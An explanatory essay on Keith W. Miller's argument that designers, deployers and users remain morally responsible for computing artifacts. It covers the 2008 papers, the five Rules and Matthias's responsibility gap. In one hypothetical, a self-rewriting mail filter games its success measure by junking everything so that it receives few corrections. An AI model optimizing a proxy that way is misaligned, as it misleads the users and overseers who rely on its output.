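# Keith W. Miller's position that humans stay responsible for what AI systems do

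## Keith Miller's work and what it means to be responsible for a machine

Keith W. Miller is an American computer scientist and computer ethicist. Since the 2000s he has argued, mostly with co-authors, that the people who design, deploy and use a computer system stay morally responsible for what it does, however autonomous, adaptive or complex it becomes. On this view, a program can cause harm but cannot be blamed for it, and the people who build and run it are not excused just because there are many of them.

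Other writers have taken the opposite view. In 2004 the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed that some software counts as a moral agent. That year Andreas Matthias also described a "responsibility gap", in which a learning machine does harm and nobody can fairly hold a human responsible. Miller developed his replies with the philosopher Deborah Johnson and the computer scientists Frances Grodzinsky and Marty Wolf, among others, who deserve as much credit for the arguments as he does.

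### From software testing to ethics

Miller received his doctorate from the University of Iowa in 1983. *Keith Miller Professional Experiences* lists teaching posts at the College of William and Mary and software consulting for NASA's Langley Research Center for ten years and a hospital radiology department for five. He moved to the University of Illinois Springfield in 1993 and to the University of Missouri–St. Louis in 2013, where he holds an endowed chair in the College of Education. According to IAFOR's speaker biography, *Keith W. Miller*, he has been president of the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology and received its Joseph Weizenbaum Award for 2011.

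Miller's early research dealt with how likely a program is to fail. *Keith Miller Peer-Reviewed Publications* includes a 1992 paper, written with six colleagues, on estimating the probability of failure when testing has found no errors. The simplest version of that problem has a textbook answer. If every failure rate between 0 and 1 is considered equally likely beforehand, and the program then passes *n* randomly chosen tests, the estimated chance of failure on the next input is 1/(*n* + 2). After 998 clean tests, that is one in a thousand, which might be acceptable for a word processor but would be far too high for a machine that delivers radiation.

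Miller kept running into the question "How good is good enough?" and turned to philosophy when he saw that mathematics alone would not answer it, according to the University of Illinois Springfield's *Professor Keith Miller studies computer ethics and robots* (2010). In that interview, he described computer ethics as getting people who build computer systems to "care about the human impact" of their work. He also worried about armed robots, whose makers had so far been reluctant to let them fire on their own. He called robots and other artificial agents "intelligent beings that aren't carbon based like us". This is consistent with his view that they cannot bear blame, though the phrase is surprising, because a machine could be intelligent without being answerable for anything.

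Miller put this work into practice by helping to write professional codes. With Donald Gotterbarn and Simon Rogerson, he wrote the articles that presented the Software Engineering Code of Ethics to the profession, first in a 1997 version and then in its approved form in 1999. A joint task force of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, two large professional bodies in computing, produced the code. Miller later worked with Gotterbarn, Wolf and others on the ACM's revision of its own general code, completed in 2018.

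In *The Public Is the Priority*, a 2009 article, Gotterbarn and Miller used three cases, one fictional and two from news reports, to show how a software engineer can use the 1999 code to reach a decision when ethical demands conflict. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) disputes that a code can do this. It argues that the values in a code conflict as soon as an engineer applies them to real software, so the code is easy to follow when everybody benefits and nearly useless when somebody has to weigh one legitimate value against another. The 2018 ACM Code says that it is not an "algorithm for solving ethical problems" and offers itself as a basis for decisions. The critics reply that the real basis is then the engineer's own deliberation. This is a fair objection to codes as decision procedures, but it does not weaken Miller's view of responsibility and may even support it.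 If the decision depends on the engineer's judgement, the engineer is a proper person to answer for the result.

Miller also spoke about these subjects to public audiences. His *Invited Papers, Panels, Talks, Workshops, Demonstrations and Exhibits* lists a lecture at Yale in January 2012 on "The Rules", a set of principles about moral responsibility for computing artifacts (anything people make that includes a running program). He spoke at the University of Kentucky in November 2017 on "Humility and humanity in the age of sophisticated machines", and at George Mason University in October 2020 on "AI Ethics: A Long, Bumpy History; and a Short Fuse". In September 2024 he gave a keynote in Osage Beach, Missouri, "Doing the right thing when a robot walks into your classroom", and helped run a workshop on the same theme that day. Of these talks, the Yale lecture most clearly corresponds to a published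 work, an article on the Rules and trust that Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf published later in 2012.

### Causing harm, being liable and being to blame

Suppose a hospital infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, delivers ten times the dose the nurse typed in. Its software loses the decimal point after one rare sequence of keystrokes. The patient suffers lasting harm, and the family asks who is responsible.

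They could be asking what caused it. The pump did, and the nurse's keystrokes and a line of code that somebody wrote years earlier contributed. Causal responsibility is just this kind of contribution, so even a falling branch can have it. Or they could be asking who has to pay. That is legal responsibility, or liability, and in many countries the manufacturer of a defective product owes compensation even if nobody in the company was careless. Someone is morally responsible for an outcome if they are the proper person to answer for it and deserve praise or blame for it. If a tester had reported the fault and a manager shipped the pump anyway to meet a deadline, the manager is to blame, whatever a court decides about the company. The nurse helped cause the injury but deserves no blame for it, having typed the right number.

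Miller's claim is about moral responsibility, and it covers the future as well as the past. The manager has to answer for the overdose and has a duty to get the other pumps out of the wards.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts share three conditions for blaming someone fairly. The person must have had a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it, must have been able to know and consider the likely consequences, and must have acted freely. With computers, most of the difficulties concern control and knowledge.

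Control over a machine can be spread among many people. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Over two years in the 1980s it massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found software errors, but also poor testing, a bad interface, inflated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. They concluded that it was hard to blame any single person, since each failing might have been harmless without the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Time and distance make it worse, because the designers of an automated decision system fix its rules in advance and rarely meet the people it affects years later. Users also do things with software that its designers never imagined.

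According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people in cases of "many hands" could have acted differently, so moral responsibility does not disappear, although it becomes hard to say who should answer and make amends. Much of the later dispute over learning machines concerns whether they only make the responsible people harder to find or leave nobody responsible.

Computers undermine people's knowledge in a different way, partly because their workings are hidden and partly because they seem well informed. One Therac-25 operator testified that she had grown used to ignoring the machine's cryptic error messages because there were so many and most had nothing to do with patient safety. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but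 their captains did not object because they assumed that the cruiser's sophisticated Aegis defence system gave its crew information that they lacked. American judges have used risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the scores were calculated, in part because the method was a trade secret.

Still, ignorance excuses people only up to a point, and it excuses them less as experience with a technology grows. Batya Friedman discussed a programmer who released an experimental "worm", a program that copies itself, and lost control of it when it spread much faster than he expected. Few people had any experience of worms then, so it was at least an open question whether he had been negligent, but nobody could offer the same excuse now.

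Software can also limit people's freedom to act, though in these cases responsibility can sometimes be traced quite easily. Where software decides on benefits or issues speeding fines, the official at the counter can change very little. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in 2002 that responsibility for such decisions had moved to other people, the managers and computer experts who turn the law into code.

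A moral agent is a being, such as a normal adult, that others can hold to moral standards for what it does. An artificial agent is a program or robot that acts for long stretches without human supervision, interacts with its surroundings and adapts to them. The two are easy to confuse because they share the word "agent". The word "autonomous" is also confusing because engineers and philosophers use it differently. Engineers call a robot autonomous if it can carry out complex tasks for a long time without a human in the loop. Philosophers usually call a person autonomous if she acts on her own thoughts and motives, which is a more demanding standard. A robot could easily meet the engineers' definition without meeting the philosophers'.

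A sociotechnical system is an artifact together with the people, institutions, laws and customs that make it work. The infusion pump is part of one, along with the nurse, the hospital's purchasing office, the maker's complaints desk and the regulator. An investigator who examines the whole system, not just the pump, will probably find several people who could have caught the lost decimal point.

### The early papers

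Miller's early papers on ethics were about people. In *Paramedic Ethics for Computer Professionals*, Collins and Miller (1992) applied the phrase "moral agents" to computer professionals, whose special skills give them power and therefore responsibilities. They assumed that most computer professionals want to do the right thing, but thought they lacked skill in reaching a reasonable ethical decision. They therefore supplied guidelines for those who have to decide in a hurry.

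Two years later W. Robert Collins, Miller, Bethany Spielman and Phillip Wherry made Miller's old question the title of an article, *How Good Is Good Enough?* (1994). They observed that even software that perfectly matches a perfect specification can do harm when somebody misuses it. Errors are therefore inevitable, and the question of quality becomes when to release a program and how to protect people from the errors that remain. They illustrated the stakes with the January 1990 failure that crippled AT&T's long-distance telephone service. A software provider might be a company or a lone programmer, and a user might be a secretary with a word processor, a pilot in a fly-by-wire aircraft or an engineer in a nuclear power plant.

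The article drew on the political philosopher John Rawls for a standard of fairness between these parties. Rawls looked for rules that people with both shared and conflicting interests could accept. In his best-known thought experiment, people choose the rules without knowing what position they will occupy. For software, this would mean that people set the standard for releasing a program without knowing whether they will be selling it or sitting in the aircraft it flies. The article did not treat inevitable error as an excuse, which is important for Miller's later position. Someone still has to decide how much error is tolerable and for whom, and that person can decide badly.

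In *Virtual harms and real responsibility*, Huff, Johnson and Miller (2003) examined harm done to people through software. Their case, as the book-chapter version explains, was the "rape in cyberspace" that the journalist Julian Dibbell reported in 1993, a virtual act of sexual violence in an online community. They concluded that virtual actions have consequences for flesh-and-blood people, even when no one is physically touched, and so the humans who control those actions have responsibilities for them. Johnson had already written a standard textbook, *Computer Ethics*, whose 2009 edition Miller's *Keith Miller Book Contributions and Web Collections* credits to "D. Johnson with K. Miller".

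They counted as controllers both the player, who directs a character, and the designer, who controls what happens indirectly by building the virtual world. Including the designer links this paper to the later arguments about robots. The control condition is easy to meet for a character in an online world, because the character does what its player tells it to do. They called their analysis preliminary, and it leaves open the harder case of an artificial agent that acts for long periods without a player.

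In *Angels and artifacts*, Miller and David Larson (2005) approached that harder case through medieval theology. Thomas Aquinas had considered whether angels could be moral agents, given that they might not be independent enough of God for their choices to be their own. Miller and Larson compared this question with newer proposals for moral agents: the artificially intelligent programs discussed by Floridi and Sanders, the distributed intelligence of a network, and the speed bump, which the sociologist Bruno Latour had described as an object that embodies a moral intent. They examined these proposals from a software developer's perspective and observed that the philosophical arguments may have practical consequences for developers and the people whom computing affects.

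The angels would interest a developer because a program relates to its programmer somewhat as an angel relates to God, and in both cases one can ask whether the choice belongs to the creature or to its maker. The analogy is weakest when the program can alter itself, since it may then do things its programmer neither wrote nor expected. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), by Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, examined whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for what it does.

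## Why software that learns is not a moral agent: the argument of 2008

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf wrote *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* in reply to a proposal that a program could be a moral agent without having a mind. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argued that moral agency does not require thinking, feeling or free choice, and they called this "mind-less morality". They did not claim that computers have any of these abilities.

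### Agents without minds

Their method depends on levels of abstraction. A level of abstraction is the set of features of a system that an observer chooses to look at. The owner of a car might look at where it is parked and whether it has an alarm, while a mechanic looks at the engine, and each ends up with a different description of the same car. Floridi and Sanders think that whether something is an agent also depends on the level. At the level they recommend, an agent has three features:

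- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

One of their examples is Menace, a machine made of matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses. Donald Michie described it in 1961. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position on the board, and each box contains coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random and plays that move. The operator removes the drawn beads after a loss, doubles them after a draw and quadruples them after a win, so that with enough games Menace stops losing.

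Somebody who watches a single game cannot see Menace learn. Its play improves over a tournament, so at that level it is adaptable and counts as an agent. But somebody who opens the boxes sees only an operator adding and removing beads under a fixed written rule, and at that level Menace is not adaptable. Floridi and Sanders accept all three descriptions, but they think the tournament view suits most modern software because its users cannot read the code.

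Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it can perform morally significant actions, which are actions that can cause good or evil. They imagine two agents, H and W, that monitor hospital patients and learn from earlier treatments. H kills a patient and W cures one. One agent is a human being and the other is a program, but an observer at the chosen level cannot tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders argue that if the human is a moral agent, the program must be one too.

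Floridi and Sanders accept the objection that nobody blames a program. They separate accountability from responsibility, in definitions that *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) quotes. An agent is accountable for something good or evil if it caused it, but to be responsible it must also have "the right intentional states". A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing child is the source of a good outcome, even though the search was a game to the dog. Similarly, engineers can repair, disconnect or delete a harmful program without punishing it.

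They also propose a test for whether such an agent is good or evil. A mail filter, for instance, might count as good if it misplaces no more than a certain percentage of messages. But people still have to choose that percentage, which means answering Miller's old question, "How good is good enough?"

Part of this dispute is about what "moral agent" means. As *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes, several authors use "artificial moral agent" in an undemanding sense that does not raise questions of responsibility. If being a moral agent means being open to blame, then the programs that Floridi and Sanders describe are not moral agents by their own account. The real disagreement is about whether to keep looking for a responsible human when teams build software out of other people's components and some of it then alters itself. Floridi and Sanders thought it outdated to assume that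 an investigator could always find one, and they counted it as an advantage of their view that the search could stop, whereas Miller and his co-authors wanted it to continue.

### Looking at the table

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf used the same method to reach a different conclusion. They distinguished the user's view of an artificial agent, LoA1, from the designer's view, LoA2. At LoA2 the agent is a table that lists, for each state and input, what the agent does and which state it enters next. The table for a real program would be too large to manage, but a toy mail filter needs only three rows.

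| Row | When this happens | The filter does this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A message arrives from somebody in the address book | Puts it in the inbox |
| 2 | A message arrives from a stranger | Puts it in junk if its subject line contains a word with a count of 3 or more, and otherwise in the inbox |
| 3 | The user moves a message to junk | Adds 1 to the count of every word in its subject line |

Suppose the user marks three advertisements as junk, headed "Your prize", "Your free gift" and "Your last chance". The next day a hospital that is not in her address book sends her a message headed "Your appointment", and the filter puts it in junk. At LoA1 the filter has learned, but badly. It is interactive and seems adaptable. It lacks only autonomy in Floridi and Sanders's sense, and a timer that lowered the counts every night would make it autonomous in that sense.

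At LoA2, the three rows are the same as at release, and only the numbers have changed. Whoever wrote row 3 could have worked out on paper that a common word like "your" would soon reach 3. According to Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, an agent with an unmodifiable table is not a moral agent, and its designer bears "full responsibility" for what it does.

A new version of the filter can rewrite its own rows. Every night, row 3 replaces rows 1 and 2 with whichever variant would have left the user with the fewest messages to move by hand over the past month. The table is now modifiable, although row 3 stays the same. If row 3 can also replace itself, the table is fully modifiable, and eventually nothing of the original may be left.

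After a few weeks this filter might send everything to junk. The user corrects the filter when she sees advertisements in her inbox, but she rarely opens the junk folder, so a filter that junks every message would get almost no corrections. The designer never wrote a row that does this and may be astonished by the result. But the designer chose to measure success by corrections, and decided that nobody would check the new rows before they took effect.

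Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf suppose that an agent with a fully modifiable table is capable of "learning*" and "intentionality*". The asterisks distinguish the machine's versions from the human ones, so the argument can proceed without settling whether a program really learns or intends anything. In the filter, learning* would be the nightly rewriting, and intentionality* would be something like its persistent drift towards fewer corrections. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argue that even if such an agent meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency, the designer "retains strong moral responsibility".

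The change from "full" to "strong" is a concession. If an office manager installs the three-row filter on a hospital's emergency inbox against the designer's advice, the manager is also to blame, so "full" cannot mean that no other person is to blame. It presumably means that none of the responsibility passes to the machine. "Strong" no longer guarantees this. The user whose corrections shaped the new rows may share the responsibility, and conceivably so may the agent itself.

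The concession is smaller than it sounds, because shares of blame need not add up to a fixed total. If two people push a boulder onto a house, each may deserve as much blame as one person who did it alone. A bigger problem is that "strong" is vague. If one designer tested the self-rewriting filter for a year and another released it after a weekend of testing, both would keep strong responsibility, but they surely would not deserve the same blame.

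The argument from the fixed table is also open to an objection from functionalists, who think that having a mind depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of. They could point out that human learning disappears too if one describes a person at a low enough level, since neurons strengthen and weaken their connections under physical laws that nobody can modify. Anyone who says an unmodifiable table rules out moral agency in a program would then have to explain why unmodifiable physical laws do not rule it out in people.

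I do not think the table alone can answer this objection.

 

The better reply is that the filter's table, unlike the laws of physics, has an author. Aquinas would have said that the laws of physics have one too, which is why his angels were useful to Miller and Larson. But this reply relies on the designer, so whether the table is fixed or modifiable no longer matters much.

### Choosing how to describe a machine

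In *Un-making artificial moral agents*, published in the same journal in the same month, Johnson and Miller (2008) made a different argument. They treated the dispute as a struggle over what independently behaving computers should mean to people, rather than an inquiry into what such systems truly are or which feature they lack. Different groups understand a new invention differently, which scholars of technology call "interpretive flexibility", and one understanding may eventually win.

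Johnson and Miller argue that choosing a level of abstraction cannot prove that a program is a moral agent, because the choice already reflects somebody's purpose. The choice can also be dangerous if it hides the people who make and run the system. Where responsibility is at stake, they want descriptions that keep it "tethered to humans", a phrase that *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) quotes from them. A patient who missed her appointment could hear that "the filter junked the letter", or that a company sold a filter that treats the word "your" as a warning sign. Both descriptions are true, but she needs the second to know where to complain.

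This argument has limits. If the question is only which description is useful, Floridi and Sanders are not wrong, and their description is useful for some purposes. A technician who quarantines an infected file, for example, does not need to know who wrote the virus. A belief can also be dangerous and still be true. If somebody did build a machine that deserved blame, calling it a mere tool would be a mistake, even if that helped victims find a human defendant.

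Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, offers a reason for the tether that does not depend on its good effects. Her example is an app that monitors a user's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the information is ambiguous. This makes sense because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, and the workings of the software alone cannot explain it. According to Popa, any goals a system set for itself would be sub-goals that serve the ones people gave it. She accepts that such a system has a kind of agency, though not moral agency. Her argument is a good reason to keep the designers in the explanation, but a weaker reason to deny that the machine could ever be responsible, since people also get many of their goals from evolution and their parents.

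### The robot and the hole

A robotics experiment later gave Miller a case in which the description mattered. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a robot that could predict the consequences of its own actions and those of other robots. It compared its possible next moves using an internal simulation of itself and its surroundings, which Winfield called a "consequence engine". An added "ethical" rule let it choose a move that endangered itself if this would protect another robot.

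The robots were about the size of hockey pucks. The one with the rule was called the A-robot, after Isaac Asimov, whose fictional First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. Others, called H-robots, stood in for humans. When an H-robot headed for a hole, the A-robot was supposed to move into its path. The A-robot succeeded every time when only one H-robot was in danger.

The team then sent two H-robots towards the hole at once. Both fell in in 14 of 33 trials, according to *A Major Flaw* (2014), a summary of the press coverage. In the other 19 trials (58%), the A-robot saved at least one, and sometimes both. Rutkin (2014) reported the experiment for *New Scientist* in *Ethical trap*, under a headline about a robot "paralysed by choice of who to save".

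Winfield (2014) was more careful in *On internal models part 2*, calling the robot "minimally ethical" and saying that the team did not claim it was ethical "in any formal sense". He also called it an "ethical zombie" because it could not choose how it behaved.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky took the headline's phrase for the title of their 2017 reply, *This "Ethical Trap" Is for Roboticists, Not Robots*. They accepted that computers make decisions, in the sense that they choose between options, but argued that an ethical decision must also be part of a process by which the agent develops ethical expertise. They concluded that it was misleading to suggest that this robot made ethical decisions. They called it a "simulated robot", although only the humans in the experiment were simulated. But they were right about the headline, because "paralysed by choice" suggests a robot in anguish. It would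 be plainer to say that its program did not select a rescue in time, which is something its programmers could change.

Their definition of an ethical decision is harder to accept. An old judge who has stopped learning from her cases still makes ethical decisions. And a robot that adjusted its rule after every lost H-robot would come closer to meeting the definition, which is awkward for people who had argued in 2008 that learning* does not relieve the designer of responsibility. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* defends the word "ethical" more modestly, on the grounds that such a robot can attend to "one kind of moral consideration" even if it cannot choose the right action overall. That seems fair, as long as nobody infers that the robot is to blame when it fails.

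Later work by Winfield's side supports Miller better than the definition does. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield used a robot that waved its arms to stop a person from choosing the wrong button. They made it competitive or aggressive by changing one line of code. If one line separates a helpful robot from an aggressive one, whoever can edit that line bears a great deal of responsibility for how the robot behaves. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield wrote that responsibility for robots' good behaviour "must always lie with human beings", whether or not the robots have explicit ethical rules.

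### Could a designed machine be responsible?

None of this rules out that a much more sophisticated machine could be responsible. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List compares AI systems with corporations. On his account, an intentional agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on those representations. Corporations meet these conditions, and economists explain what they do by treating them as agents. List tentatively concludes that AI systems, like corporations, might qualify as responsible moral agents under certain further conditions.

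Other functionalist arguments threaten Miller's position less than they seem to. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) uses Floridi's later idea that agency comes in degrees to place language models on a spectrum, but having some agency does not by itself make a model partly to blame for what it does. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan argue for building machines that represent moral rules explicitly and act on them. Their crudest example is a car that, when it cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group. They mostly set aside machines with consciousness and free will. One could accept their whole case for building such cars and still hold the manufacturer responsible for what the cars do.

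Gudmunsen (2025) challenges the claim about machines more directly. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä had argued that artificial agents cannot be responsible because somebody designed them. They compared such agents to people whom others have manipulated and who are therefore not meaningfully in control of what they do. Gudmunsen replies that philosophers already discuss "design cases", which involve imaginary people who seem not to be responsible because of how they came to exist. In Alfred Mele's well-known case, a goddess assembles a human embryo so that the man who grows from it will perform a particular act thirty years later. He deliberates like anybody else, and the case raises the question of whether he is to blame for the act.

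Some philosophers hold him responsible, because his origin does not matter if he can now reason and control himself. Others disagree, and have to explain what he lacks. Gudmunsen argues that every reply he considers allows someone to design a responsible agent, though some replies constrain the designer much more than others. His argument is about what is possible, and does not show that any existing machine is responsible. But if it is right, the fact that a machine has a designer is not enough to show that it isn't responsible. That also weakens the reply to the functionalist about who wrote the filter's table.

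But if the act was a murder, the goddess who planned it is to blame, whatever one decides about the man. Miller likewise claims both that machines are not responsible for what they do and that the humans behind them would remain responsible even if the machines were. List and Gudmunsen challenge the first claim. The second matters more for Miller's purposes, and Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf had defended it separately when they granted the agent learning* and intentionality*. Similarly, when a soldier commits a crime under orders, both the soldier and the officer who gave the orders can be guilty. Even List wants regulators to keep autonomous systems out of high-stakes settings unless their makers have engineered them to be moral agents or somebody has agreed in advance to take on the liability.

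The second claim is not true of every creator, though. Parents make a child and shape her character, but people do not usually blame them for a crime she commits at forty. Unlike a parent, a software designer chooses what counts as success for the program, may sell thousands of copies, and can often withdraw or repair them. These are good reasons to hold the designer to a stricter standard, but they are weaker when she can no longer change the program or could not have foreseen what it would become. Unlike the goddess, who foresaw everything, the designer of a filter that rewrites all its own rows may foresee very little.

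## Five rules for shared responsibility, and the objection from unpredictable software

The 2008 papers mostly concerned one designer and one program. Commercial software usually has dozens of authors, a company that sells it, another that installs it and thousands of people who use it, and each of them can blame somebody else. In 2010 Miller began drafting the Rules, a short statement of what all these people are responsible for.

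### A statement anyone could sign

The project began at a workshop that the Poynter Center for the Study of Ethics and American Institutions held on 3 and 4 March 2010. About 40 people discussed ethical guidance for "pervasive and autonomous" information technology, such as small networked devices that work in the background of daily life. According to *The Rules* (Davis, Miller and Wolkenstein, 2011), Ken Pimple, the workshop's director, suggested some principles for this technology, but Miller thought people first needed principles for computing artifacts in general and started to write them.

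Miller jokingly called his draft a "manifesto", after the Manifesto for Agile Software Development, and asked Deborah Johnson, Chuck Huff and Joe Herkert what they thought of it. By May the contributors included Helen Nissenbaum, who had written about many hands in computing, and Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, who were working on how to program ethics into machines. The contributors revised the draft by email, and in July Miller sent version 22 to 77 people, many of whom had not been at the workshop. The first version had two principles, the next had three rules, and version 27 had five. A coordinator collected suggestions, combined them and sent each new version to everybody who had signed.

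Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012) report in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* that over 50 people from nine countries had signed the Rules by 2012. Computer users can sign them as well as professionals. The Rules do not belong to any organisation, so nobody can expel a signatory who breaks them, and Davis and colleagues acknowledged questions about the Rules' authority. They wanted to record what people in the field agreed on, because academics, and philosophers in particular, tend to write about their disagreements.

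### What the Rules require

In paraphrase, the five rules in version 27 are:

1. People who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with others who do the same and with people who knowingly use the artifact as part of a sociotechnical system.
2. A person's responsibility does not shrink simply because more people become involved. Each person answers for the artifact's behaviour and for its effects after release, as far as that person could reasonably foresee those effects.
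3. People who knowingly use an artifact are morally responsible for that use.
4. People can design, develop, deploy or use an artifact responsibly only if they make a reasonable effort to take account of the sociotechnical systems around it.
5. People who design, develop, deploy, promote or evaluate an artifact should not deceive users, openly or by implication, about the artifact, its foreseeable effects or the systems around it.

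Rule 1 applies to phone apps and robots alike, with no exception for software that learns. Grodzinsky and colleagues point out that most software developers disclaim all warranties, even when people use the software as intended. A disclaimer may protect a developer in court, but under Rule 1 it cannot remove her moral responsibility.

Rule 3 extends responsibility to users, and under Rule 4 everyone should learn something about the setting in which the artifact will work. Grodzinsky and colleagues advise a user with an unusual purpose to ask the developer about it first. That is hardly practical for someone using a popular spreadsheet program, but a school that wants to rank its pupils with one could at least test the results on last year's class.

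Rule 5 extends to people who promote or evaluate artifacts, such as a salesman or a testing laboratory. Grodzinsky and colleagues illustrate it with an Intel processor that made errors in some divisions. Intel first said that the error was extremely unlikely to occur and would be expensive to fix, and replaced the chips free of charge only under pressure from engineers. Honesty about such defects also affects what other people can foresee, because an engineer who does not know that a chip divides wrongly cannot foresee what it will do in an aircraft.

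### Many hands

Rule 2 is the most original of the five, and it addresses the problem of many hands. Suppose a letting agency uses a program to screen flat applicants. The designer matched applicants to court records by surname and date of birth, knowing that this would sometimes confuse two people. She included a setting that sends doubtful matches to staff, but the agency turned it off to save time. The program then links a woman to an eviction in a city where, according to her application, she has never lived. An agent notices the discrepancy but still rejects her because of the eviction.

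If responsibility were a fixed amount to be divided, the designer, the agency and the agent might each bear a third. If the designer had belonged to a team of 98, each person's share would fall to one per cent. The woman would still have no flat, but hardly anyone would bear much responsibility for that. A company could protect its staff by having more of them approve each design.

Under Rule 2, an investigator asks separately what each person did, what they could foresee, and what they could have done instead. The designer foresaw the confusion and could have matched on more details. The agency knew it was removing a safeguard, and the agent had the evidence in front of him. Any of them could have prevented the rejection, and none is less to blame because the other two are also at fault. Adding 97 colleagues to the design team would not change the designer's blame unless it changed what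 she knew or could do.

The word "simply" in Rule 2 allows for such changes. If the agency had promised to check every doubtful match by hand, and the designer had good reason to believe it, she would be less to blame because she had taken care, not because the agency was also responsible.

Compensation, unlike blame, has to be divided. If the woman's loss comes to $6,000, she should not collect $6,000 from each of the three. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, objects that calling responsibility "distributed" does not settle how to distribute it. He mentions the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The candidates for responsibility include the software developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the car's user, the pedestrian and the state regulator, and some of them may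 have an interest in misrepresenting what they did. Under Rule 2, nobody has to give each candidate a percentage of the blame, but somebody still has to find out who knew what and when, which may be impossible if nobody kept records.

The case is harder if nobody behaved badly. For example, the designer may have assumed that agencies would leave the safeguard on, the agency may have assumed that matches were nearly certain, and the agent may have seen only a red cross on a screen. Each mistake is small, and including more people only adds more small mistakes, so Rule 4 is more useful here than Rule 2. The designer should have asked how agencies work, and the agency should have asked how the program finds a match, so each is to blame for not knowing what the other assumed.

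### Knowing and unknowing users

Grodzinsky and colleagues illustrate Rule 3 with an example from 2010. After the website WikiLeaks published classified American documents, several financial companies stopped dealing with it, cutting off its main source of funds. Its supporters posted a program on Facebook and encouraged people to install it. The organisers then used the volunteers' computers to carry out a distributed denial-of-service attack, flooding the companies' websites with messages until hardly any customers could reach them.

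Attackers usually install such a program secretly, so the owner of an infected computer takes part in the attack without knowing it. Rule 3 does not apply to her, and the people who deployed the program are responsible. The WikiLeaks volunteers chose to install the same kind of software, knowing that it gave somebody else control of their machines, so Rule 3 does apply to them. Under Rule 2, their responsibility does not reduce that of the organisers.

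Somebody who has ignored a year of security warnings falls in between. She does not know that her computer is attacking a bank, but she could easily have prevented it. Rule 3 covers only knowing use, so any criticism of her would have to be based on Rule 4. The volunteers are more relevant to learning machines. They could not control what their computers did after they joined, and may not have known exactly when the attack would begin, but this is a poor excuse because they gave up control on purpose.

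### A machine that nobody controls

The most serious objection to the Rules predates them by six years. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to deserve blame for what it does.

He begins with ordinary machines, whose owners usually meet the conditions of knowledge and control. An owner can learn from the operating manual what the machine will do, so she can decide how to use it. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

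But nobody can write a manual for behaviour that a machine has not yet learned. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that photographs the ground it crosses, records the difficulty of each stretch, and uses these records to choose its route. It falls into a hole. The operator on Earth did not send it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle chose its route using data it had collected on Mars. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child.

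Matthias argues that more testing would not solve the problem. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and adjusts to the results, so some of its attempts have to fail. If it keeps learning after release, it will also keep making mistakes. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program itself. With each of these techniques the programmer loses more control, and she becomes a "creator of software organisms" rather than a coder.

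A human supervisor cannot always step in, either. The machine may have better information than the supervisor, or may handle too much for the supervisor to follow, like a system that runs 16 elevators in a building of 90 floors. Matthias thinks that society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work. Society must therefore either blame people unfairly or find a new way to deal with harms for which nobody is responsible.

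Rule 2 seems to concede Matthias's point, because it makes people answerable only for effects they could reasonably foresee, and he argues that they cannot foresee the effects of a learning machine. The rule even seems to reward ignorance, since a developer who understands her program less will foresee less. The word "reasonably" prevents the most obvious abuse, because a developer who skips the tests is still responsible for what they would have shown. But it does not help when even a careful developer could not have predicted the harm.

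However, whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. Another of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns to reduce waiting times and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could have foreseen that the system would occasionally strand somebody, even though nobody could have foreseen that it would strand this man that morning. If 999 people wait 20 seconds and one waits 30 minutes, the average wait is still only about 22 seconds, so optimizing for a low average does little to prevent such cases. The manufacturer could have added a rule that nobody waits longer than five minutes, just as the maker of the robot pet could have limited its speed.

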